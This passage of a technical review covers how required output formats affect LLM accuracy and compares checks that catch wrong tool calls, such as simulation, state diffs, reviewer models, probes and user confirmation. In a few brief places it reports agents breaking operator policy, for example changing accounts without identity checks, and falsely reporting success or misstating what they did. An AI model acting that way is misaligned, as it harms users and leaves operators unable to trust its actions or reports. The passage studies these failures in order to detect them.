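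They also scored leniently, counting a right answer even if the format was broken. For the maths problems, they first extracted answers with a program, but it missed correct answers inside unfamiliar markup. Replacing the program with a language model as judge cut the measured accuracy loss on maths from 10.1 points to 6.6.

| Model | Free-form accuracy | Change when the prompt asks for a format | Change when a grammar also enforces it |
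|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

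The open-weight models were tested in 72 combinations of model, task and format. Of these, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, which in 36 cases was already present when the prompt merely requested the format. Only three combinations showed a loss solely under enforcement. Enforcement raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% for free-form answers.

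The average over four formats understates the effect of enforcing JSON, the format tool calls normally use. On the maths problems, asking the six open-weight models for JSON lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, and enforcing it increased the loss to 11.0 points. Qwen3-8B lost 9.1 points when asked for JSON and 15.6 when it was enforced, and SmolLM3-3B lost 11.9 and 22.8. The request still accounts for more than half of each total loss.

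Lee and colleagues point to output length as a reason that asking for JSON can lower accuracy even when the object has a field for reasoning. In about 110,000 paired answers, 71% of the structured outputs were shorter than their free-form counterparts, by a median of 162 tokens over all pairs. Answers that were right in free form were most likely to become wrong when the format shortened or lengthened the output most. In those extreme groups, more than 40% did. This is a correlation, and the hardest problems probably have both the longest working and the least stable answers. Still, the results fit badly with an earlier conjecture by Kokane and colleagues that the extra colons, spaces and indentation of structured formats lengthen the output and leave less of it for the task.

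The three newer commercial models lost no accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format but no grammar enforced it. GPT-5.4 nano gained 13.5 points on the logic puzzles in JSON. Lee and colleagues checked a sample of those gains and found real reasoning errors in the free-form answers, so the template seems to have made the model work through the clues more reliably.

GPT-5.4 nano is also the only model that failed strikingly. It did as well with enforced JSON as in free form, but enforced XML cut its maths accuracy by 59 points and enforced LaTeX by 29. Its outputs shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and some answer fields held a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." With the same XML prompt and grammar, GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5% and its predecessor, GPT-5 nano, scored 86.7%. Lee and colleagues think that OpenAI trained the newer model on structured output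 in JSON and that the training did not carry over to the other formats. OpenAI lets developers enforce their own grammars on tools that take free text, so an agent could plausibly have the same problem.

Letting the open-weight models reason first and format afterward recovered most of the lost accuracy. Reformatting a finished free-form answer in a second pass significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened two. Extended thinking, in which the model writes hidden reasoning before its visible reply, improved 43 and worsened 11. On a separate LaTeX writing test, the second pass recovered part of the lost quality, while extended thinking did not close the gap and sometimes widened it.

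The measured recovery is somewhat inflated, because the second pass often scored higher than the free-form answers it was meant only to reformat. For Qwen3-8B on the science questions, it scored 7 points higher. Reformatting an answer cannot make it more accurate, so the second pass either changed some answers or put right answers into a form that the scorer could read.

### Matched prompts

If most of the accuracy loss comes from asking for a format in the prompt, then also enforcing that format should reduce accuracy only a little. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, keeping the prompt fixed and switching the mask that enforces the format on and off. They derived that a mask cannot make an allowed answer less likely, which implies no loss.

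The table shows the last-letter puzzle under two prompts. The first specifies a JSON object with a reasoning field and an answer field. The second specifies free-form reasoning followed by a JSON object that holds only the answer, and the mask applies only to that object. In these runs, the mask enforced the format but did not determine the answer.

| Model | Reasoning inside JSON, no mask | Reasoning inside JSON, mask | Free working then JSON, no mask | Free working then JSON, mask |
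|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 1.8% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 35.8% | 42.5% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.6% | 55.8% | 55.2% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6% | 75.6% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1% | 86.7% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.4% | 92.7% | 93.9% | 94.7% |

The mask never lowered a score, and its large gains, such as Qwen3.5-9B's, came from making answers readable, since an unreadable answer counts as wrong. Comparing the two masked columns is more informative, because every output there is in the required form and the only difference is whether the model reasons inside JSON. Llama 3 8B scores 52 points lower when it does. The newer Qwen models lose about 2 points or less, and Qwen3-8B scores slightly higher inside JSON.

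On grade-school maths, the accuracy lost by reasoning inside JSON is smaller and shrinks as models get larger. With the format and the type of answer enforced, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.4% inside JSON and 75.8% with free working, while Qwen3-8B scored 90.9% and 91.4%. The working was usually shorter inside JSON, which agrees with Lee and colleagues' account. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, wrote about 164 tokens per problem inside JSON and 281 with free working.

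Nguyen and colleagues built a harder version of the puzzle, with eight names instead of four, after all the models were released, so no model can have seen it in training. Qwen3-4B scored 19.1% inside JSON, even though the mask also required exactly eight letters, and 33.4% when it could work freely. Qwen3.5-27B scored 81.1% and 83.9% respectively.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports results that point the other way. It tested three models on 200 grade-school maths problems, with five random seeds and thinking switched off, and like Lee and colleagues it separated the effect of asking for JSON from the effect of enforcing a JSON grammar. Asking for JSON either changed accuracy little or improved it on all three models. Enforcing the grammar lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B.

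A likely explanation is that asking for JSON does not lower accuracy when the model does not fully comply. In Nguyen and colleagues' maths runs, the older Llama 3 8B answered a JSON prompt with a parseable object only 58.7% of the time, and a common reason for failure was that it wrote free-form working with the JSON at the end. A lenient scorer gives credit for those answers. When a grammar blocks the working, accuracy drops, and the drop appears to come from enforcement. A model that follows the prompt from the start has already lost that accuracy before the grammar is applied. Whether the loss is attributed to the prompt or the grammar therefore depends partly on how closely the model follows the prompt, which would make the large figure for Llama and the small one for Qwen compatible with Lee and colleagues' results.

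### No causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios

Differences in average scores can also come from the wording of the instructions that accompany a format. In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of the instructions from that of the format using causal inference, statistical methods for telling causes from associations. They set out five possible causal structures: one in which neither the instructions nor the format affects output quality, two in which only one of them does, and two in which both do.

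Across eight reasoning tasks, GPT-4o's scores on ordinary metrics were sometimes higher with structured output, sometimes lower and sometimes unchanged. A causal analysis found no effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios. In three of the other five, the effect of the format was mixed with that of the specific instructions. OpenAI's o3, which is trained to reason at length before answering, was less sensitive to the format than GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

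This is good evidence that the prompt causes many of the accuracy losses attributed to structured output in a capable model. It is weaker evidence that structured output causes no loss on hard problems, where the next set of experiments found a 12-point loss for the same model.

### Why the same format helps one model and hurts another

The studies disagree less when four factors are considered separately: how hard the problems are for the model, what the prompt asks for, how much room the model has to work, and how the scorer reads the answers. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, varied the first three in tests of commercial models, using one scoring method and no grammar-constrained decoding.

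**Difficulty for the model.** On 100 grade-school maths problems, asking four models for JSON changed their accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. On 100 of the hardest problems from a competition maths set, the effect varied between models.

| Model | Step-by-step free text | Equally detailed prose instructions | JSON with a long schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
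| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Fan's explanation is that a model can handle the format along with the task only if the task leaves it spare capacity. Sonnet and Haiku had almost the same accuracy in free text, but on the problems both solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665. By this account, Haiku had much less spare capacity.

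Sonnet's apparent immunity is less certain than the table suggests. When Fan later repeated the long-schema condition, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, although its other scores stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic serves the model. That may be right, but an unexplained 30-point drop in the condition being tested is a reason for caution.

The long schema took 1,774 characters to describe and asked for the known values, the approach, verified steps and more. The middle column of the table controls for the effect of these extra instructions, because its prompt asked for the same content in prose. The instructions alone lowered Haiku's score by 8 points, and the JSON lowered it by a further 28. Shorter schemas did much less harm. With one reasoning field and one answer field, Haiku scored 90.3% and GPT-4o 58.7%, both slightly above their free-text scores in the same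 batch.

GPT-4o scored 17.0% when the schema had only an answer field, while Haiku scored 89.7% with the same prompt. Nothing enforced the format, so Haiku could have written out its reasoning before the object, which a strict grammar would prevent.

The long schema also made replies run into the output token limit. At 2,048 tokens, 49% of Haiku's JSON replies were cut off. Raising the limit to 8,192 brought its accuracy from 52.5% to 84.0%, within 5 points of free text. Truncation therefore caused most of the study's largest accuracy loss from formatting, and a developer can fix it by raising the limit. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit, and raising it barely changed the model's score, so its 28-point loss has some other cause.

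Fan reports no parsing failures because the scorer used the last number in the reply whenever it could not parse the object. A truncated reply therefore counts as a reasoning error. In a real application, an object without its closing brace is a syntactic failure, and the program would probably retry the request. This lenient scoring exaggerates the harm that formats do to reasoning, while strict scoring, as in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, makes unenforced output look worse than it is.

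### Stronger models

Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in any of these studies. On 133 problems from the AIME, a difficult American maths competition, its accuracy fell from 96.2% in free text to 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in free text and three only in JSON. On the graduate science questions that Lee and colleagues also used, its accuracy was 4.0 points lower in JSON. The two losses are statistically significant only when combined, and Fan decided to combine them after seeing the results. With extended thinking on, JSON accuracy on the AIME problems rose to 94.7%.

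These figures suggest that structured output lowers accuracy by a few points at most, on problems near the limit of what the model can do. Capable models may lose no accuracy on easy tasks because those tasks are well within their ability. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, and most agents now do some form of thinking before the visible output. Both changes should reduce the loss on a given task, though the hardest tasks given to agents tend to get harder as models improve.

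The output format can change a model's answers even when a question requires no reasoning. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) tested 44 models on open questions such as "Name a tree", first in prose and then in a data format. In the data format, answers shifted towards the most common one, and average surprisal, a measure of how unusual an answer is, fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Only six models changed significantly when considered individually, all towards more common answers. For an agent, the effect would matter where the user has left a value open, such as a meeting title, and schema checks and most accuracy tests would miss it.

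### What happens with tool calls

Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to function calling, because a tool's schema often encodes what a correct call must contain, while a request for LaTeX only specifies how an answer is presented. A list of permitted values can rule out wrong answers, as the four-letter rule did in Nguyen and colleagues' puzzle. Tool calls also vary in how much reasoning they need. Filling in "Leo", a date and "30" from a sentence that states them takes almost no reasoning, so a required format has little to disrupt.

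There is less direct evidence on tool calls. In 2024 Kokane and colleagues found that structured output did worse than unstructured output on a function-calling task because of format errors, which strict mode now prevents. Ray's small-model calendar experiment, in which correct calls fell by almost half under enforcement, is still the worst result for ordinary arguments, though the mask alone probably did not cause the drop.

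Fan's experiment with GPT-4o-mini is the most useful because it used the same hard maths problems throughout and changed only how the model had to deliver the answer.

| How GPT-4o-mini delivers the answer | Accuracy | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, step by step | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode, no schema | 51% | 436 |
| JSON with the long schema in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| A forced tool call | 10% | 328 |

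When the request forced a tool call, the model wrote only the arguments, with no text before them, and the arguments were a poor place to work through a problem. The 50-point loss therefore reflects the missing reasoning more than any effect of JSON itself.

The loss disappeared when the interface allowed text alongside the tool call. Claude Haiku 4.5, which can write both in the same reply, scored 88% this way and 87% in free text. When the tool was optional, GPT-4o wrote both text and a call in 70 of 100 replies and scored 57%, about the same as its free-text result. GPT-4o-mini also scored 57% when the tool was optional, with no loss of reasoning accuracy, but it used the tool in only 8 of 100 replies, which in an agent would mean 92 missing calls.

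Putting the reasoning in one round and the tool call in the next avoided both problems. GPT-4o-mini then scored 59% and Haiku 86%, each within a point of its free-text score, but GPT-4o lost 5 points.

| Model | Free text | Reasoning, then a tool call in a second round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 59% |

Submitting the answer to a competition problem is an extreme example of a tool call. The closest everyday cases are arguments that the model has to derive, such as a refund that depends on three earlier payments, a start time one hour after a tour ends in another time zone, or a database query. For those, forcing a call from a model without hidden reasoning is the riskiest option, and the errors are likely to be valid numbers of the right type, which strict mode accepts. On models that still accept forced calls, a developer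 can instead let the model choose the tool and ask it to write a sentence or two of working first, or put a short reasoning field before the derived argument in the schema.

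## Checks that catch well-formed wrong calls

To catch a wrong call that satisfies its schema, a check must compare the call with information the schema lacks, such as the data behind the tool, the user's request or the user's answer to a question. In tests, such checks have raised agents' task success by about 2 to 13 points but have often more than doubled the running time. There is good evidence that they catch skipped steps, policy violations and needless actions, but less that they catch plausible wrong values, such as the 180 minutes in Ray's experiment.

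| Check | What it compares the call with | Would it stop the 180-minute meeting? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules inside the tool | Live data and fixed policies | Only if the extra time breaks a rule |
| Simulated run with a model as judge | A checklist drawn from the request | Probably |
| Comparison of final states | A written description of the right result | Yes in a test, but in daily use nobody has written one |
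| Second model | The conversation | Probably |
| Hidden-state probe | Patterns in the model's earlier errors | Unknown for so small a model |
| User confirmation | What the user wants | Yes, if the user reads the duration |

### Rules inside the tool

The calendar function can look up Leo, reject a date in the past and test whether both people are free. These checks need only ordinary code and a database query or two. They catch any call that breaks a rule the developer thought of, so they would stop the 180-minute meeting only if, say, Leo had another appointment between 10:30 and 13:00.

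Developers often leave such rules in the prompt, where the model may ignore them. *Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026) describes an airline agent, built on GPT-4o, that called `book_flight()` without calling `check_availability()`, though its policy required it to check seat availability before booking. Policy violations were the largest class of failure in the paper's test on τ²-bench, at 31%. The developer could have the booking function check the seats itself, or accept only a code that `check_availability()` has just issued. The function can then compare the code with a record of those issued and reject an invented one, which a schema pattern cannot do.

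The same remedy would work for a fault reported in *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026). In seven instances, OpenAI's o4-mini changed a customer's account without first verifying the customer's identity.

### Messages that let the model repair a call

A rule that rejects a call is more useful if the model can then fix the call. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) gave nine models 224 tasks on working copies of Slack, Google Calendar, the file service Box and the project tracker Linear. The agents wrote code that called these services directly. A language model labelled the errors in 4,032 runs.

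Errors during execution appeared in 23% to 30% of runs and were the easiest to recover from. Agents recovered from them 54.8% of the time when the prompt included documentation for the service. Agents that left part of a task undone never recovered, presumably because they received no error message about the missing work.

After an error, looking up the correct value also correlated with higher scores for eight of the nine models, and repeating the same call correlated with lower scores for eight. These correlations don't establish cause, since a stronger model may be better at both the task and recovering from errors. They still suggest that a message such as "No Leo Hartmann in the directory; search with `find_person`" is more useful than "invalid attendee".

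An empty reply can be worse than an error because an agent may mistake it for success. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to collect files into a research hub. It used the wrong part of Box's interface, received a null value and reported success. With documentation, it found the right functions and completed the task.

The 180-minute call produces no error, so nothing prompts the model to repair it. The tool could at least return "Booked with Leo, 8 December, 10:00–13:00" instead of "Success", so that both the model and the user could compare the booking with the request.

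### Simulated runs

*Gecko* lets agents try out tool calls in a simulation, where mistakes have no real effects. An ordinary schema check runs first, and then a language model compares the arguments with the tool's descriptions. If a share-price tool expects a ticker symbol, "Apple Inc." passes the schema check because it is a string, but the language model should reject it.

If the call passes, a model writes a plausible response and updates a text record of the task's state. For example, if a shopping cart holds three apples, a call that removes one changes the record to two. At the end, a judge model turns the user's request into a checklist and checks the record against it. If the attempt fails, the planning model receives the reasons and tries again from the same starting state, up to three times. A successful plan goes into the prompt of the real agent, which then calls the real tools.

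On single calls, the model-based check caught 63% to 71% of semantic errors in arguments, depending on the model, and rejected no correct arguments. Its prompt includes an instruction to treat doubtful values as valid, which probably explains both the missed errors and the lack of false rejections. The model has to decide whether a value fits the parameter's description and falls in a sensible range. A duration of 180 minutes does both, so this check would probably let the call through. The judge at the end is more likely to stop it, because its checklist should include a 30-minute meeting.

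The table shows accuracy with and without simulation. The BFCL figures average single-call and multi-turn tests.

| Model | BFCL, alone | BFCL, with simulation | τ²-bench, alone | τ²-bench, with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 84.6% | 54.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.0% | 85.2% | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 81.1% | 85.5% | 87.9% |

Some of the largest gains came on requests that no available tool could serve. GPT-4o's accuracy on these rose from 84.2% to 95.8% on the curated tests and from 78.5% to 93.4% on user-contributed tests.

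On BFCL's basic multi-turn tasks, GPT-4o scored 61.0% alone and 72.0% with the full system. Removing only the argument checks lowered the full system's score to 70.5%, while removing only the judge lowered it to 61.5%, so nearly all the gain depended on comparing the whole result with the request. Some of the gain also came from extra computation, since a majority vote among five ordinary attempts reached 66.0% with slightly more tokens than the simulation used.

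On single-tool tasks, allowing three retries raised the average time from 7.5 to 18.1 seconds and the cost from about 1.0 to 2.6 cents. In the airline part of τ²-bench, GPT-5 mini used three times as many tokens and its success rate rose from 57% to 65%.

A simulator also cannot determine which flights exist. For τ²-bench, the researchers therefore ran the read-only tools for real and simulated the ones that change data. This seems sensible for most agents, since a lookup rarely does harm.

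### Comparing the final state with the intended one

Pysklo and colleagues score an agent by what it changed. Their software copies every table before and after the run and lists the rows that the agent added, deleted or altered. It then tests the list against conditions written for the task. In a simplified version of their format, the condition for the meeting with Leo would be:

```json
{"diff_type": "added",
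 "entity": "events",
 "where": {"attendee": "Leo", "date": "2026-12-08",
           "start_time": "10:00", "duration_minutes": 30},
 "expected_count": 1}
```

The 180-minute meeting does not match, so the task fails. The method accepts any sequence of calls that reaches the right result, but the task scores zero if the agent makes a change that the conditions do not account for. For example, an agent that deletes an unrelated file scores zero even if it meets eight of ten conditions.

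Someone has to write the conditions for each task, which is feasible for a test suite but not for a live calendar. In daily use, a developer can enforce a weaker general rule, such as that a request to book one meeting may add one event and change nothing else. That rule would catch a stray deletion but not a wrong duration. The check also runs after the change, so it prevents harm only if the agent works on a copy or the application can undo the result.

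A correct final state can hide errors. The score in *Agent-Diff* doesn't cover what the agent tells the user, so an agent that books 10:00 but announces 11:00 passes. Sharma and colleagues found that 48 of 58 runs (83%) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect outcome score on τ²-bench broke at least one procedural rule. That figure overstates the problem, because the most frequent breach, writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, need not affect the result. Failing to re-check a booking after changing it matters more, because a tool call can fail silently. The same model did this 30 times.

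### Review by a second model

A second model can read the conversation and the proposed call before the call runs. Ta and colleagues had a reviewer model either approve GPT-4o's call or return criticism, which GPT-4o used to revise the call. Average success on τ²-bench rose from 48.7% to 55.8%. Success on telecom tasks rose from 41.2% to 64.0%, but success on airline and retail tasks fell slightly.

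They also published the share of failures due to each cause, with and without the reviewer. Multiplying each share by the overall failure rate gives the rough percentage of all tasks that failed from that cause, assuming the shares describe the best configuration.

| Reason for failure | Without reviewer | With reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a policy | 15.9% | 8.0% |
| Missed something in the context | 12.3% | 6.6% |
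| Chose the wrong tool | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Wrong arguments | 8.2% | 8.0% |
| Too much text around the calls | 5.1% | 11.9% |

The reviewer halved the number of policy breaches but did not change the number of wrong tools or wrong arguments. A capable reviewer should still notice that 180 minutes does not match a request for 30, but most argument errors are evidently less obvious.

Review can also spoil a good call. Ta and colleagues report that their best reviewer, o3-mini, corrected 36.8% of errors on BFCL and broke 11.7% of correct responses, which they call a 3:1 ratio of benefit to risk. The ratio misleads because correct calls are far more common than wrong ones. If a share $e$ of calls is wrong, and the reviewer fixes a share $h$ of those and breaks a share $b$ of the rest, it helps only when

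$$
e\,h > (1-e)\,b, \quad \text{that is,} \quad e > \frac{b}{h+b}
$$

With these figures, the reviewer would fix more calls than it breaks only if the agent were wrong more than 24% of the time. If 50 of 1,000 calls were wrong, the reviewer would fix about 18 of them and break about 111 of the correct ones.

The reviewer cannot have broken 11.7% of correct responses across all requests that need a tool, so that figure must describe some narrower group. Accuracy on those requests rose from 90.9% to 91.8%, but breaking that many correct responses would have lowered it to at most 89.4%, even if the reviewer had fixed every wrong one. An earlier version of the reviewer made each reply take 6.2 times as long, and each conversation on τ²-bench take 2.4 times as long.

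Much of the harm came from a reviewer that misinterpreted its task. In 23% of cases, it requested results from a call that had not yet run. Adding one instruction reduced these wasted rounds to 8%.

#### Reviewing only some calls

A November 2026 experiment in *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues) tests which calls deserve review. It randomly assigned each proposed call either to be reviewed by GPT-6 Luna or to run directly. The difference in final results estimates the effect of a review at that point, which comparing reviewed and unreviewed agents cannot do for individual calls.

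Review helped a GPT-5 nano agent in a simulated shop with both lookups and changes. For individual tools, the evidence that it helped was clear for cancelling orders and changing items but inconclusive for changing payments. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing lookups made almost no difference on average, although reviewing requests for account details helped.

In the result closest to the calendar example, from a simulated phone, reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls to a tool that builds a timestamp from a date and a time raised the task score by 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6). Across all time and calculation tools, the gain was 1.8 points and could have been zero. The researchers did not adjust for testing 33 tools at once, so one or two such results could arise by chance. They present the estimates as a way to choose targets for further trials.

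Fixed rules can also select which calls to check. *TwinCheck* (Dai and Huang, 2026) considers replacing a call only if it undoes an earlier successful action that the user did not ask to undo, repeats a call that has just failed, or uses an old value where the user's latest message gives a new one. The software builds an alternative, and a model compares the two calls, presented in both orders. On 159 multi-turn BFCL tasks, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 45.3% to 58.5%, and no previously successful task failed.

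The model's judgement contributed nothing to that gain, because it approved all 71 replacements across this test and a later extension. In all 37 rescued tasks, the agent had reversed a vehicle control it had just set. This is a good reason to write a simple rule once the same mistake keeps appearing in a log. None of the three situations covers a duration the model got wrong on its first attempt.

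### How reliable model judges are

Judges do well when they have a specific checklist and a record of the result. The judge in *Gecko* accepted 96.7% of successful solutions when the tools were real and 91.3% when they were simulated. It rejected 87.5% of failed solutions in both cases, so one failure in eight got through.

They do much worse with only a conversation and a set of general rules. The system that Sharma and colleagues built extracts rules from the agent's instructions and has GPT-5 mini score each run against them. Its score for following the output rules separated failed from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.68. AUROC is the chance that a checker ranks a random failure as more suspicious than a random success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At one threshold, the score flagged 48% of the failed runs. In a manual check of 13 reported breaches, all 13 were real, but breaking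 a rule is only a weak sign that the task failed. Each run took about nine model calls, 139 seconds and 2 cents to evaluate.

Finding the faulty step is harder still. *Diagnosing with Insights* tested this on 303 runs, each with a decisive error inserted. A model that read the whole run at once found the exact step in 2% to 4% of cases and named the type of failure in 18% to 21%. Breaking the run into a graph of steps and testing each for particular faults raised these figures to 28–31% and 42–46%, but took 25 seconds for a short run and up to about 750 for a long one. An operator who asks a model to find the faulty call in a long log should expect a wrong answer most of the time.

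### Probes of the model's internal state

A probe skips the text of the call and looks at the numbers inside the model that wrote it. Yeats and colleagues recorded the hidden state, a long list of numbers that each layer of the network produces, at the last token of every call. They did this for every fifth layer. For each recorded layer, they trained a simple classifier on 70% of the labelled calls and tested it on the rest. It computes

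$$
p(\text{wrong} \mid z) = \sigma(w^\top z + b)
$$

where $z$ is the hidden state, $w$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

The researchers excluded any of the 18 models with an error rate of about 20% or more. For most of the others, the AUROC was above 0.80 at most layers, and it was about 0.06 higher for 70-billion-parameter models than for those with about 8 billion. A simpler signal, how low a probability the model assigned to its own call, reached an AUROC of 0.80 for the large models and 0.62 for the small ones.

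A probe set to catch 90% of the wrong calls also flagged about 34% of the right ones for the large models and 50% to 60% for the small ones. If an agent using a large model made 1,000 calls and 50 were wrong, the probe would catch 45 of them and also flag about 320 correct calls.

| | 70-billion models | 8-billion models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calls flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong calls missed | 5 | 5 |
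| Right calls flagged | 323 | 475–570 |
| All flagged calls | 368 | 520–615 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 12% | 7–9% |

A person reviewing every flag would see seven false alarms for each real error with a large model, and more than ten with a small one. The probe makes more sense as a filter for a slower check by a second model. With a large model, the second model would review 368 calls instead of 1,000, and the error rate among unreviewed calls would be 0.8% instead of 5%.

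The AUROC on BFCL may also overstate how well the probes work, because many of the errors there come from Java and JavaScript items. A detector that only recognised those two languages would flag 73% of watt-tool-70B's errors and 15% of its correct calls, for an AUROC of 0.79. On the all-Python Glaive set, where this shortcut does not exist, probes reached 0.92 to 0.98, so they pick up more than the language. However, probes trained to find wrong values on one of the two sets and tested on the other reached only about 0.70 to 0.75, and a developer with new tools can expect results closer to that.

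A schema would also catch some of the errors that a probe catches. Probes worked much better on Llama-3.1-8B, where a schema could catch most errors, than on Hermes-3, a related model trained for tool use. At 90% detection, the false-alarm rate was 15% to 35% for Llama and 50% to 60% for Hermes-3. However, probes trained on some types of error also detected others, often with an AUROC above 0.75.

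A probe adds almost no computing time, but it requires labelled examples of mistakes and access to the model's internals. Developers who use a commercial model through its provider's API don't have that access, so they can't use a probe.

### Asking the user

Only the user knows for certain that the meeting should last 30 minutes, but asking takes their attention. If 5% of calls are wrong, a program that has the user confirm every call asks 19 needless questions for each useful one. People who face that many prompts will probably stop reading them.

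The usual compromise is to ask for confirmation only before actions that are hard to undo. The judge's instructions in *Gecko*, for instance, require explicit consent before an irreversible action. Which wrong calls get through depends on which actions the developer chooses to include. In *Agent-Diff*, 26% of tasks involve deleting something and 73% involve creating something. A program that asks only before deletions would interrupt about a quarter of these tasks but book the three-hour meeting without asking.

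If the model writes the confirmation question, the user may approve "Book 30 minutes with Leo?" and the model may then send a call for 180 minutes. The application should build the question from the call's actual arguments and show them in a readable form, since the error is easier to catch in "10:00 to 13:00" than in `"duration_minutes": 180`.

The application should also store the approved call and run it unchanged, because a model may alter the call when it writes it again. *DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should ask before acting, checked whether models' calls reproduced a proposed action. Of 1,133 calls to the right tool, 57.9% matched the proposal exactly, and 88.3% matched under a more tolerant comparison. In the larger of its two studies, two human reviewers judged that 93.9% and 96.0% of the calls meant the same as the proposal. The remaining few per cent are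 enough to defeat the purpose of asking for approval.
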